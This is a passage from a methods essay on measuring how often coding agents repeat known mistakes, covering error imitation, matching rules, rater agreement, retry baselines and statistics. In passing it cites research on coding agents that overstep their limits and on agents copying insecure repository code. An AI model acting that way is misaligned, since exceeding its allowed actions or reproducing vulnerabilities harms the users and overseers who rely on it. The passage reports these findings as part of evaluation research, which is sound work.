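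More importantly for recurrence, each of the 200 later errors came after the agent had already made and fixed an error of the same type in the same run. The 76.0% measures how often agents recovered from an error, so it can't show how often they avoided one. In the running example, the agent would still rewrite the imports on Tuesday but would think of the build after two minutes. The developer would lose less time, but the recurrence rate would stay the same. These agents also weren't writing code, so the figure may not carry over to coding agents.

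A model can therefore have the relevant history in context and still not apply it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a separate category for actions that are unfaithful to the interaction history, such as repeating a completed step or ignoring an earlier result. It distinguishes these from errors that occur because the history no longer fits in the context. Better retrieval could help AIDE, but it couldn't help an agent that ignores a result or a project rule it can already read.

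*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) tests application more directly by giving agents their own previous attempt at a task. The agents learned from failed attempts in some environments but not others. So $a$ is unlikely to be a fixed property of a model, and a value measured on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

### Imitating errors in the context

A failed attempt can also make the same failure more likely. Language models learn to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so they may follow text full of errors with more errors.

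*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones to control how many were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the lower the accuracy, even though the history stayed the same length. Very large models handled an error-free history almost perfectly but still got worse when it contained errors.

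Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that failed solutions can still make reasoning models perform worse. They gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two failed solutions, and told the models to check those solutions before writing their own. The models typically scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when they saw no earlier solution. On a test of reasoning about short programs, one failed solution lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 75.8% to 54.9%.

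The two results probably differ because the tasks do. In the running-total task, the reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their written reasoning, so wrong answers had little chance to mislead them. In Cheng and colleagues' task, the models had to read the failed solution closely, as a coding agent usually does when debugging its own work.

Stronger models lost much less accuracy. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one failed solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on competition mathematics, so it isn't clear whether their accuracy would drop as little on code.

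Accuracy still fell on most of the tests when the prompt included a warning that the solution was wrong and an instruction not to copy it. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of answers, the model's new answers were closer in structure to the failed one than answers written from scratch were. Filtering or rewriting the failed solutions before the model saw them recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A memory store that saves whole failed trajectories, even clearly labeled ones, could therefore bring back some of the mistakes it is meant to prevent.

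*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each on 50 programming problems that the model had failed on its first try. The models tried again, either from scratch or after a conversation in which the same wrong program appeared five times as the model's own reply. The conversation lowered the success rate by 36% on average. A wrong program suggested by the user lowered it by 45%. Nobody in these conversations said the program was wrong, so the test is closer to an agent whose mistake has gone unnoticed than to one that has been corrected.

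Seven smaller models also took a multiple-choice test after seeing a randomly chosen wrong answer repeated ten times. When they answered incorrectly, they chose the repeated answer between 75% and 99% of the time. An even spread across the three wrong options would give 33%.

This is why starting a new session sometimes helps an agent that is stuck in a loop. The agent no longer sees its failed attempts, so it can't imitate them. But it also no longer sees what the developer said about them, so it is more likely to repeat the same mistakes in later sessions.

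### Imitating errors in the codebase

Bad examples stay in the repository when a new session starts. Sun and colleagues removed the code at 20 sites of known memory-safety vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure in one and insecure in the other. When the similar code was insecure, the share of attempts that produced working code without the vulnerability was 35.4 percentage points lower on average across five recent models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

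The effect was weaker when agents had no need to consult the existing code. In 96 other tasks, agents wrote a new web application alongside finished ones that it didn't depend on. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty project, while secure ones raised it by 4.4.

In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the repository's style widened the gap, and telling them not to copy bugs narrowed it but didn't remove it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain their vulnerable code, in 76.5% of cases the agents attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere. This agrees with the experiment, where only the similar code changed, though an explanation given afterwards isn't strong evidence of what caused the choice.

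So $p_0$ depends on the repository as well as the model. If a developer corrects the agent's new function but leaves the old insecure one it copied, the agent can copy the old one again in the next session.

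## Deciding whether two mistakes are the same

Counting repeats of a known mistake requires a rule for deciding when a later mistake is the same one. Researchers have used at least four: both failures produce identical error text, the agent takes an action that someone listed in advance, the descriptions of the two failures are similar, or both failures get the same label. The choice of rule can change the measured recurrence rate several-fold even if the agent behaves the same way. Much of the work on these rules is about mathematics, simulated robots or financial questions, so the rules apply to coding agents better than the reported percentages do.

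### Identical error text

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, matched wrong answers by what they call an error signature. They gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 24 independent tries at each of 500 mathematics problems and 509 short programming problems. The signature is the final answer in a standard form for mathematics, and the full text the tests return for programming. A wrong answer counts as a repeat if an earlier wrong answer to the same problem has the same signature.

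| Problem set | Repeats among wrong answers, Qwen3-8B | Repeats among wrong answers, Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 45.7% | 47.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.8% | 40.5% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The models kept nothing between tries, so this is how often a stateless model repeats itself on one problem.

The MBPP+ figures are probably high partly because the signatures are coarse. Each problem has three tests, and the feedback lists each failed test with the exception it raised. When a Python program returns a wrong value, that exception usually doesn't include the value. Two programs with unrelated bugs can therefore produce the same feedback if they fail the same tests, and there are only seven ways to fail at least one of three tests. LiveCodeBench's feedback on a wrong answer includes the program's output, which makes accidental matches less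 likely.

The number of tries matters too. Suppose a model always fails a problem, and picks among $m$ wrong answers with equal probability. After $n$ tries, the expected share that repeat an earlier answer is

$$1 - \frac{m}{n}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n\right]$$

If an agent picks at random from ten equally likely wrong answers, any two tries have a 10% chance of matching. The share of tries that repeat any earlier one grows with the number of tries, from 18% after five to 62% after 24. A study that compares each failure with all earlier ones will therefore find more repetition the longer it runs, even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

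Comparing each answer only with the one just before it avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues did this in another experiment, where each model saw its previous wrong answer and tried to revise it. Averaged over both models and all three problem sets, the models repeated the same wrong answer 62.8% of the time without feedback and 35.9% with feedback.

Feedback clearly helped, but a fresh start would often have helped more. For each wrong answer, Chen and colleagues checked how often it appeared among the 24 independent tries. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B repeated its previous wrong answer in 60.9% of revisions with feedback, but that answer made up only 16.6% of independent tries. Revising with feedback produced fewer repeats than independent tries in only one of the six combinations of model and problem set, and then narrowly (36.4% against 38.2%). The models seem to have been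 imitating the wrong answer they were shown. When Qwen3-8B saw the verdict on a mathematics answer but not the answer, its repeat rate, averaged by problem, fell from 51.6% to 12.4%.

Error messages are easy to compare once someone strips out the file paths, line numbers and times they often contain. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the error text is a result of the model's wrong program. In the running example, however, the missing-module error appears before the agent has done anything wrong, and it also appears in sessions where the agent goes on to run the build. Matching text there shows only that the agent was in the same situation, so someone still has to check what it did next.

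### An action listed in advance

Researchers who design the tasks can specify beforehand which action would be a repeat. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household robots. In each of its 2,554 episodes, the agent receives a record of earlier events in a home and then a task that depends on something in that record. For example, if the record shows that the top drawer is locked and the agent tries it again instead of using another drawer, it has repeated an avoidable mistake.

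Their Error Recurrence Rate for a group of $N$ episodes is

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(1, \frac{E_i}{\max(1, K_i)}\right)$$

where $E_i$ is the number of repeats in episode $i$ and $K_i$ is the number of decisions in it that depend on memory. The minimum clips each episode's contribution at 1. Since $K_i$ is 1 in every episode of the benchmark, ERR is simply the share of episodes with at least one repeat. An agent that goes back to the locked drawer five times counts the same as one that goes back once.

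This rule needs no human rater, and it counts only mistakes that the agent could have avoided by using the earlier record. It also separates repeating a mistake from failing the task. If an agent looks for a book in its old location, then finds it in the new one and completes the task, ERR still counts the first search as a repeated mistake.

Some of the errors that ERR counts are not recurrences, though. In two of the four task families, the agent has to remember where an object was or notice that it has moved. The record for these tasks contains no earlier mistake, and ERR counts a trip to the wrong kind of furniture. Only the other two families, with 466 episodes between them, have a failed or corrected action in the record. Liang and colleagues give the four families equal weight, and the two without an earlier mistake can account for most of the average ERR. For GPT-5.4-mini, their share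 is about 62%.

ERR also divides by all episodes, including those where the agent never reaches the decision. A weak model may therefore have a low ERR only because it gets lost before reaching a locked drawer. On the tasks with locked or blocked containers, InternVL3-8B had an ERR of 10.3%, the lowest of any model without an added memory system, but it completed only 5.3% of those tasks. Gemini-3-Flash had a higher ERR, 14.1%, and completed 60.5%.

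A repeated mistake can also be a coincidence. Liang and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the decisive evidence from the record, but they report only success rates. GPT-5.4-mini completed 19.0% of the locked-container tasks with the evidence and 20.5% without it, so it may not have been using the record on those tasks at all. If so, its ERR would be about the same without the evidence.

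*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding, with hidden tests that an agent can pass only by using evidence from earlier sessions. For the running example, a suitable trigger would be "edits an import statement while the shared package is unbuilt". A script could check for this in every session, but it would miss an agent that rewrote the test configuration in response to the same unbuilt package.

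### Similar descriptions

A more flexible rule compares written descriptions of failures. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, used it to study an agent that answered 500 financial-reasoning questions and added lessons to its instructions as it went. The agent failed 142 of them. For each failure, the researchers took a description of the error and its suspected cause and converted the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared pairs of embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ by cosine similarity:

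$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues counted two failures as related if their similarity was above 0.8. By this rule, 115 of the 142 failures (81.0%) resembled at least one later failure, 73 at least five, and 17 at least twenty.

How high would the 81.0% be if the failures had nothing to do with each other? Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often unrelated failures pass the threshold, but it wouldn't have to be often, because the earliest failures each have more than a hundred later ones to match. If unrelated pairs pass with probability $q$, independently of each other, the expected share of $n$ failures with at least one later match is

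$$1 - \frac{1 - (1-q)^n}{nq}$$

For 142 failures, this is 46% if $q$ is 1% and 81% if $q$ is 3.7%.

The published counts imply at least 662 matching pairs out of a possible 10,011, or 6.6%. If those matches were spread at random, about 89% of failures would have a later match. The headline figure of 81.0% is lower than that, so it is not evidence of recurrence. However, 17 failures had at least twenty matches each, and a random spread would almost certainly produce no such failures, so some failures did have descriptions that resembled many others.

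Two failures whose descriptions score above 0.8 may still have had different causes. These descriptions are all about the same kind of financial question, and a vague diagnosis such as "applied the wrong formula" could resemble dozens of others. A useful test would be to count how many pairs of failures score above 0.8 even though a person has judged their causes to be different.

Even with a good threshold, the 81.0% would not be a recurrence rate, because its denominator includes only failures. If the agent later answered fifty similar questions correctly, the figure would stay the same, because successes have no failure description to compare. Similarity also doesn't sort failures into separate groups. Monday's failure can resemble Tuesday's, and Tuesday's can resemble Wednesday's, while the similarity between Monday's and Wednesday's falls below the threshold.

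### The same label

People or models can instead assign each failure to a category and count two failures as the same if their categories match. The categories can reflect the cause of a failure, which error text often leaves out. But one wrong label can hide a true match or create a false one.

Suppose there are four equally common causes, and a labeller picks the right one 72% of the time, which is the accuracy of the cause labels in the study of 20,574 sessions. Suppose also that its errors are independent and spread evenly over the other three. Two failures with the same cause would then get the same label only 54% of the time, and two with different causes would get the same label 15% of the time. If $x$ is the true share of later failures that have the original cause, the measured share is

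$$0.54x + 0.15(1-x)$$

Such errors make remedies look less effective than they are. A remedy that cut the true share from 60% to 30% would appear to cut it from 39% to 27%. Even if it removed the original cause entirely, the measured share would still be 15%.

Real labelling errors are often systematic. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) compares an automatic rule for classifying coding agents' failures with a person who didn't see the rule's output. Their labels matched in 90% of cases with the coarsest set of categories but only 77% with six categories. The ten disagreements with the coarsest set were all between the same two categories, with the person always choosing one and the rule assigning the other.

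A model that mislabels failures consistently can still match repeated mistakes. If it labels every unbuilt package as "wrong import path", the label is false, but those failures still match each other. However, they also match real import path errors, so a model's accuracy in labeling single failures is only a rough guide to its accuracy in deciding whether two failures are the same mistake.

It is harder to decide whether two mistakes are the same when failures have several causes. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), experts and a model each labelled 73 agent runs and could give a run more than one label. The overlap between their labels, measured as shared labels divided by all labels that either side assigned, averaged 57%. The study uses these labels only for overall trends and not to explain individual runs, but a recurrence count depends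 on how individual runs are labelled.

Labels such as "cannot determine" need separate treatment, because sharing one is no evidence that two failures have the same cause. Tang and colleagues could not identify a cause in 49.5% of their faulty-implementation cases.

### Five failures under all four rules

The running example shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose the agent fails on Monday and then four more times in the next twenty sessions:

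| Day | What happens | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tests report a missing module, and the agent rewrites imports | Shared package not built |
| Tuesday | Tests report the same error, and the agent rewrites imports | Shared package not built |
| Wednesday | A code checker can't find the package's type definitions, and the agent writes its own | Shared package not built |
| Thursday | Tests report the same error as on Monday, and the agent keeps rebuilding the package | The package has a new name, but the imports use the old one |
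| Friday | Database queries fail, and the agent rewrites them | Generated database code is out of date |

All twenty later sessions contain an error the agent has to diagnose. In eight, a generated file is missing or out of date, and in four of those it is the shared package. Monday's error text also appears in four sessions: Tuesday's, Thursday's and two where the agent correctly runs the build. For the similarity rule, suppose the later descriptions score 0.95, 0.83, 0.88 and 0.71 against Monday's.

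| Matching rule | Later failures that match Monday's | Share of later failures | Repeats / opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical error text | Tuesday, Thursday | 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Trigger: edits imports while the package is unbuilt | Tuesday | 25% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Description similarity above 0.8 | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | 75% | Undefined |
| Label: "shared package not built" | Tuesday, Wednesday | 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
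| Label: "generated file missing or out of date" | Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday | 75% | 3/8 = 38% |
| Label: "wrong diagnosis" | All four | 100% | 4/20 = 20% |

Making the label coarser raises the share of later failures that match from 50% to 100%. But it lowers the recurrence rate from 50% to 20%, because the number of opportunities grows faster than the number of repeats. The numerator and denominator have to use the same definition of the mistake. Counting all four wrong diagnoses but dividing by only the four sessions with an unbuilt package would give a rate of 100%.

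Matching mistakes by identical error text and by the narrowest label both give 50%, but the two methods count different failures. A note saying "build the shared package first" could have prevented Tuesday's and Wednesday's mistakes. On Thursday, the same note would have encouraged the agent to keep rebuilding.

That suggests choosing a category that contains the mistakes one lesson could prevent. The narrowest label fits the note about the shared package, and the middle one fits a general instruction to check generated files before changing code. "Wrong diagnosis" is too broad for either, since no specific instruction would prevent all four failures.

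### A procedure for coding sessions

Before reading any later sessions, a reviewer should write down the mistake as a situation, a wrong decision and the right decision. Monday's failure could be written as "The shared package is unbuilt and something fails because of it. The agent changes code instead of running the build." This definition matches failures by cause, so it includes Wednesday's failure and excludes Thursday's.

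The next step is to find all the opportunities for the mistake, including those the agent handled correctly. Error text, scripts and text similarity are good ways to collect candidates with little effort, as long as a person or a model then reads each one and checks the cause. Reading some sessions that none of these methods selected also helps estimate how many opportunities they miss.

The record for each candidate should include a quotation that shows the situation, the agent's decision, and whatever revealed the cause. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work together, requires its model judge to quote the conversation exactly and to leave out the label if the evidence is weak. The judge uses narrow categories that a quotation can support, and the researchers merge them into three broad ones afterwards. Starting with narrow categories makes sense here too, because they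 are easier to combine later than broad ones are to split. If the evidence doesn't settle the cause, the case should be marked as unknown. The rate should then be calculated twice, once counting all unknown cases as repeats and once counting none of them.

The rater shouldn't know whether the agent had a memory store or any other remedy, since someone who expects the remedy to work may be less likely to call a mistake a repeat. Hiding this means removing retrieved lessons from the trajectory before the rater sees it. The rater also shouldn't see anyone else's labels.

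A second rater should judge at least a sample of the same cases independently. Report how often the two agree, together with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

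Raw agreement and kappa can differ a lot when repeats are rare. Suppose two raters examine 100 pairs of failures, and each finds five matches, but they have only two matches in common. They agree on 94% of pairs, since they also both rate 92 pairs as different, yet kappa is only 0.37. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which studies coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a more extreme case. One model judge had a kappa of 0.85 against human raters on one type of violation and about zero on two others, where violations were rare and raw agreement was high.

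Tang and colleagues reported only percentage agreement, arguing that unbalanced categories can make kappa misleadingly low. That is reasonable for describing a whole set of labels, but a recurrence study usually counts the rare label, so a low kappa is a useful warning. Publishing the full table of decisions lets readers see where the raters disagreed.

Estimates of agreement from small samples are very uncertain. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 for categories of defects in a system's prompts, but with only 18 defects, the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 1.00. The second rater was a panel of four language models, so even a high kappa would not show that people agree with the labels.

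Finally, decoys can show how often the procedure finds matches that can't be real. Each decoy pairs Monday's failure with one from an unrelated repository, and the raters aren't told that decoys are included. If raters call 8% of the decoys repeats, a measured rate of 10% is little evidence of real repeats. Decoys test only the matching, and a stateless agent can make exactly the same mistake twice by chance. The recurrence rate should therefore also be compared with fresh runs of that agent in the same situations, as Chen and colleagues did with their 24 independent tries.

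## Estimating a recurrence rate and testing a remedy

The matching rules determine how many times a mistake is counted as recurring. Testing whether a remedy reduces recurrence also requires a denominator to turn that count into a rate, and a baseline to compare the rate with.

### Counting opportunities

In the running example, the agent repeated the mistake at four of seven opportunities. Dividing by all twelve sessions instead mixes two quantities:

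$$\frac{\text{repeats}}{\text{sessions}} = \frac{\text{opportunities}}{\text{sessions}} \times \frac{\text{repeats}}{\text{opportunities}}, \qquad \frac{4}{12} = \frac{7}{12} \times \frac{4}{7}$$

A test command that builds the package lowers opportunities for the mistake per session, while a lesson is supposed to lower repeats per opportunity. A month of documentation work also lowers opportunities per session, even though nobody has fixed anything.

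Total errors are a worse denominator. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in a month, and four of them repeat a known mistake. If a new model avoids five of the other six, the share of repeats rises from 40% to 80%, although the agent repeats the known mistake as often as before.

An opportunity also has to be defined by conditions that hold before the agent acts, or the remedy can change the denominator. Suppose twenty sessions start with the package unbuilt and require running the tests. Without a lesson, the agent sees the error in all twenty and rewrites imports in ten. With a lesson, it runs the build first in twelve and never sees the error. It ignores the lesson and sees the error in the other eight, and rewrites imports in four of them. Counting only the sessions where the error appeared gives a rate of 10/20 without the lesson and 4/8 with it, so the lesson seems useless. Counting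 every session that started with an unbuilt package gives 10/20 and 4/20.

The recurrence rate for several mistakes can sensibly be averaged over opportunities or over mistakes. Suppose the agent repeats one mistake at 9 of 90 opportunities and another at 9 of 10. The average over all opportunities is 18%, which describes the developer's typical experience. The average of the two mistakes' rates is 50%, which is the better measure of how well a typical correction prevents repeats.

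Most teams will have few sessions in which a given mistake could recur, so any estimated recurrence rate will be imprecise. If the mistake recurs in four of seven sessions, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 84%, even if the sessions are independent.

### Plain retry as the baseline

Suppose an agent that remembers nothing solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard tasks 10% of the time. Given 50 of each, it can expect to fail 5 easy tasks and 45 hard ones, a failure rate of 50%. If it tries those 50 failed tasks again, it can expect to fail 0.5 of the easy ones and 40.5 of the hard ones, which is 41 out of 50, or 82%.

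The first failure was evidence that the task was hard, just as a breakdown in one session was evidence that the repository was difficult. The agent didn't get worse between the two attempts.

Real coding agents show the same pattern. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small model tried to fix 75 real Python bugs six times each and failed in 181 of 449 valid attempts, or 40%. When it retried those failures with the same prompt and no record of the first attempt, it failed 70% of the time.

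A remedy tested on failed tasks therefore has to beat a plain retry. In the made-up example, an agent given a lesson with no effect would still succeed on 18% of the failed tasks. Someone who compared those results with the original attempts, all of which failed, would credit the lesson with all 18%, while someone who compared the 82% failure rate with the overall rate of 50% would conclude that the lesson did harm.

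Choosing tasks that an agent has failed several times doesn't remove the problem. For *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) picked 133 tasks that an agent without memory had failed in at least two of three runs. Those runs solved at most a third of the tasks on average, yet three fresh runs without memory solved 35.3%. The researchers sensibly used the fresh runs as their main baseline.

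They also looked separately at the 68 tasks that all three fresh runs had failed. Agents with some form of memory solved between 8% and 14% of them. The baseline is 0% only because they chose tasks that every fresh run had failed. In the made-up mix, a task that has failed three times in a row succeeds on the fourth try 10% of the time, even without memory. A fourth run without memory would show how much of the 8% to 14% is chance.

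Turning off random sampling doesn't make one retry enough either. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests. For some runs they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but scores still varied. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens (short pieces of text), then one searched a single file and failed while the other searched a whole folder and succeeded.

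### Solved once and solved every time

Two standard measures describe repeated runs better than an average does. For a task that an agent solves with probability $p$, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. For $k=3$, the easy tasks in the example have a pass@3 of 99.9% and the hard ones 27.1%, which average to 63.5%. For pass^3, the values are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average to 36.5%. The results look very different if every task has a 50% chance:

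| Tasks | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 | Fails again after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 90%, half at 10% | 50% | 63.5% | 36.5% | 82% |
| All at 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

The last column follows from the same measures, since the chance of failing again after a failure is $(1-\text{pass@}2)/(1-\text{pass@}1)$.

Coding agents seem closer to the top row. One configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so it was likely to fail again on a task it had already failed.

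To estimate these measures from $n$ runs of a task, $c$ of them successful, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard unbiased formulas:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Each one is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs out of the $n$ that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). This share has to be calculated for each task before averaging, because cubing the overall 50% in the example would give both rows of the table the same pass^3 of 12.5%.

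A common shortcut, $(c/n)^k$, overestimates pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses it for a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 solved only 44 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs, though it solved 84.8% at least once.

The same measures work for a single mistake if "success" means avoiding it. The average rate is usually the right measure for a mistake that wastes ten minutes, but pass^k is more useful for one that deletes user data, because avoiding the mistake in nine sessions doesn't make up for making it in the tenth.

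### Gain over a stateless run

A sequence of different tasks has no failed attempt to retry, so the comparison is with a stateless run of the same task. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, give an agent a series of related problems, such as questions about an unfamiliar database. They run the agent once with its accumulated experience and once without it. The gain on problem $t$ is

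$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

where $r$ is the reward, meaning the agent's score on that problem. A rising score over the series could just mean that the later problems are easier. Subtracting the stateless score on the same problem removes that explanation.

To compare tasks with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

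$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

An agent whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.55 out of 1 has made a quarter of the possible improvement. If the reward is 1 for avoiding a known mistake and 0 for repeating it, the normalised gain is the relative drop in the recurrence rate. In the earlier example of an imperfect chain from writing a lesson to applying it, recurrence fell from 50% to 37%, a normalised gain of about 27%.

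A high gain can come from a weak baseline, so reports should include the raw rewards too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a normalised gain of 18.2%, but its reward was only 3.5% of the way from a fixed stateless reference to the maximum.

The baseline also needs repeated runs. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateful agent five times but each stateless one only once, and they calculated their published error margins as if the stateless score were exact. If one stateless run varies as much as one stateful run, the true standard error of the gain is about 2.4 times theirs.

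### Four arms and three kinds of task

Suppose a team finds that its agent does better after receiving a lesson. The improvement could come from the lesson's advice, from details of the failed attempt that any record would have supplied, or just from learning that an attempt failed, which might make the agent more careful. Ye and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving different information to retries of the same failure. A simplified version of their design has four arms:

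| Arm | What the agent receives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | The original prompt | Baseline |
| Failure notice | The prompt and a statement that an earlier attempt failed | Against plain retry: knowing that something failed |
| Raw transcript | The notice and a record of the failed attempt | Against the notice: knowing what happened |
| Lesson | The notice and a short text based on that record | Against the transcript: summarising |

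The last comparison is valid only if the model writing the lesson sees the same record as the agent in the transcript arm. Ye and colleagues shortened long messages in the transcript, then had the model write its lesson from that version. Every retry started from the original files, so no edits carried over. The agent did not see the correct fix in any arm.

To measure recurrence in later work, the experiment should also test all four arms on a related task and an unrelated one. Retrying the same task isn't enough, because a lesson such as "add the field in line 40 of the form" would help only with that task.

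In the running example, the same task is adding the form field again in a fresh copy. A related task is Tuesday's, a different feature that needs the same build step. An unrelated task is one the lesson can't help with, such as Thursday's, where the same error appeared because the package had a new name. Unrelated tasks that look similar are especially informative, because the agent has little reason to misapply the lesson to an obviously different task. If a lesson helps only with the same task, it probably contains the answer to that task. If it helps with related tasks but hurts performance on unrelated ones, the agent needs clearer guidance on when to apply it.

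A useful definition of "related" has to go beyond shared files or keywords. In MemDev-Bench, an earlier task is strongly related if it offers something the agent can act on, such as the same root cause or reusable code, and weakly related if it only provides helpful background. Two tasks that change different parts of the same file for different reasons are unrelated. Three engineers who labelled 2,270 pairs without seeing earlier labels agreed well (kappa = 0.88).

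The failure notice needs different wording for a new task, because "your previous attempt at this task failed" would be false. "An earlier session in this repository went wrong" gives the same kind of warning.

### Clustering and sample size

Ye and colleagues retried each of 181 failures five times, for 905 retries. Retries of the same failure tend to end the same way, so these provide much less information about the average success rate than 905 independent runs would. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this tendency as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between failures rather than between retries of the same failure.

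For $m$ failures with $R$ retries each and an ICC of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mR}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

The effective sample size would range from 181, if every retry of a failure had the same result (an ICC of 1), to the full 905 at an ICC of 0. Ye and colleagues measured an ICC of 0.40, which gives $905/2.6$, or about 348. Each failure's five retries belonged to different arms, but this hardly affects the estimate because the arm explained only 0.6% of the variation.

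Even 348 is too high for predicting results on new bugs, because the 181 failures came from only 52 tasks. Retries of the same task had an ICC of 0.37, with about 17 retries per task, so by the same formula the 905 retries are worth about 128 independent runs.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent makes results look far more precise than they are. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) includes the formula that makes this mistake in its recommendations, although a later formula in the same paper correctly accounts for the clustering of runs by task.

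The right interval also depends on what a team wants to know. If the team cares only about a fixed list of known mistakes, differences between them add no error, and it can make the average as precise as it likes by retrying each one more times. If it wants to predict how the agent will handle new mistakes, it needs to test a larger sample of mistakes. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Treating the runs as independent made the intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99.

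Comparisons between arms work differently, because each failure appears in both. If a bug is too hard for the agent whatever it receives, it lowers both success rates and contributes nothing to the difference. For success rates with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between arms, the variance of the difference over $m$ failures is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{m}$$

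Although the correlation makes the average recurrence rate less certain, it makes the difference between arms more certain when both use the same failures. At a correlation of 0.40, the variance of the difference is about 40% lower than if each arm had used different failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recurrence from 50% to 37% at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 210 independent opportunities in each arm, or about 126 that both arms share.

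Pairing doesn't remove all clustering, because a lesson that helps with one failure of a task will often help with the others. If the 181 pairs were independent, the standard error for the comparison between transcript and plain retry would be about 3.9 points. Ye and colleagues resampled whole tasks and got about 5 points. They estimate that detecting a 7-point gain would take 106 to 210 tasks with failures, and detecting a 10-point gain would take 52 to 103.

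For one pair of runs per opportunity, McNemar's test is a simple check. It uses only the cases where the arms disagree. If the agent repeats the mistake only without the lesson in $b$ cases and only with it in $c$ cases, then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose recurrence falls from 50 to 37 out of 100. If $b=25$ and $c=12$, the result is 3.89, just significant. If $b=40$ and $c=27$, the rates are the same but the result is only 2.15. The test assumes that pairs are independent, so with several opportunities per mistake it is better to resample whole mistakes.

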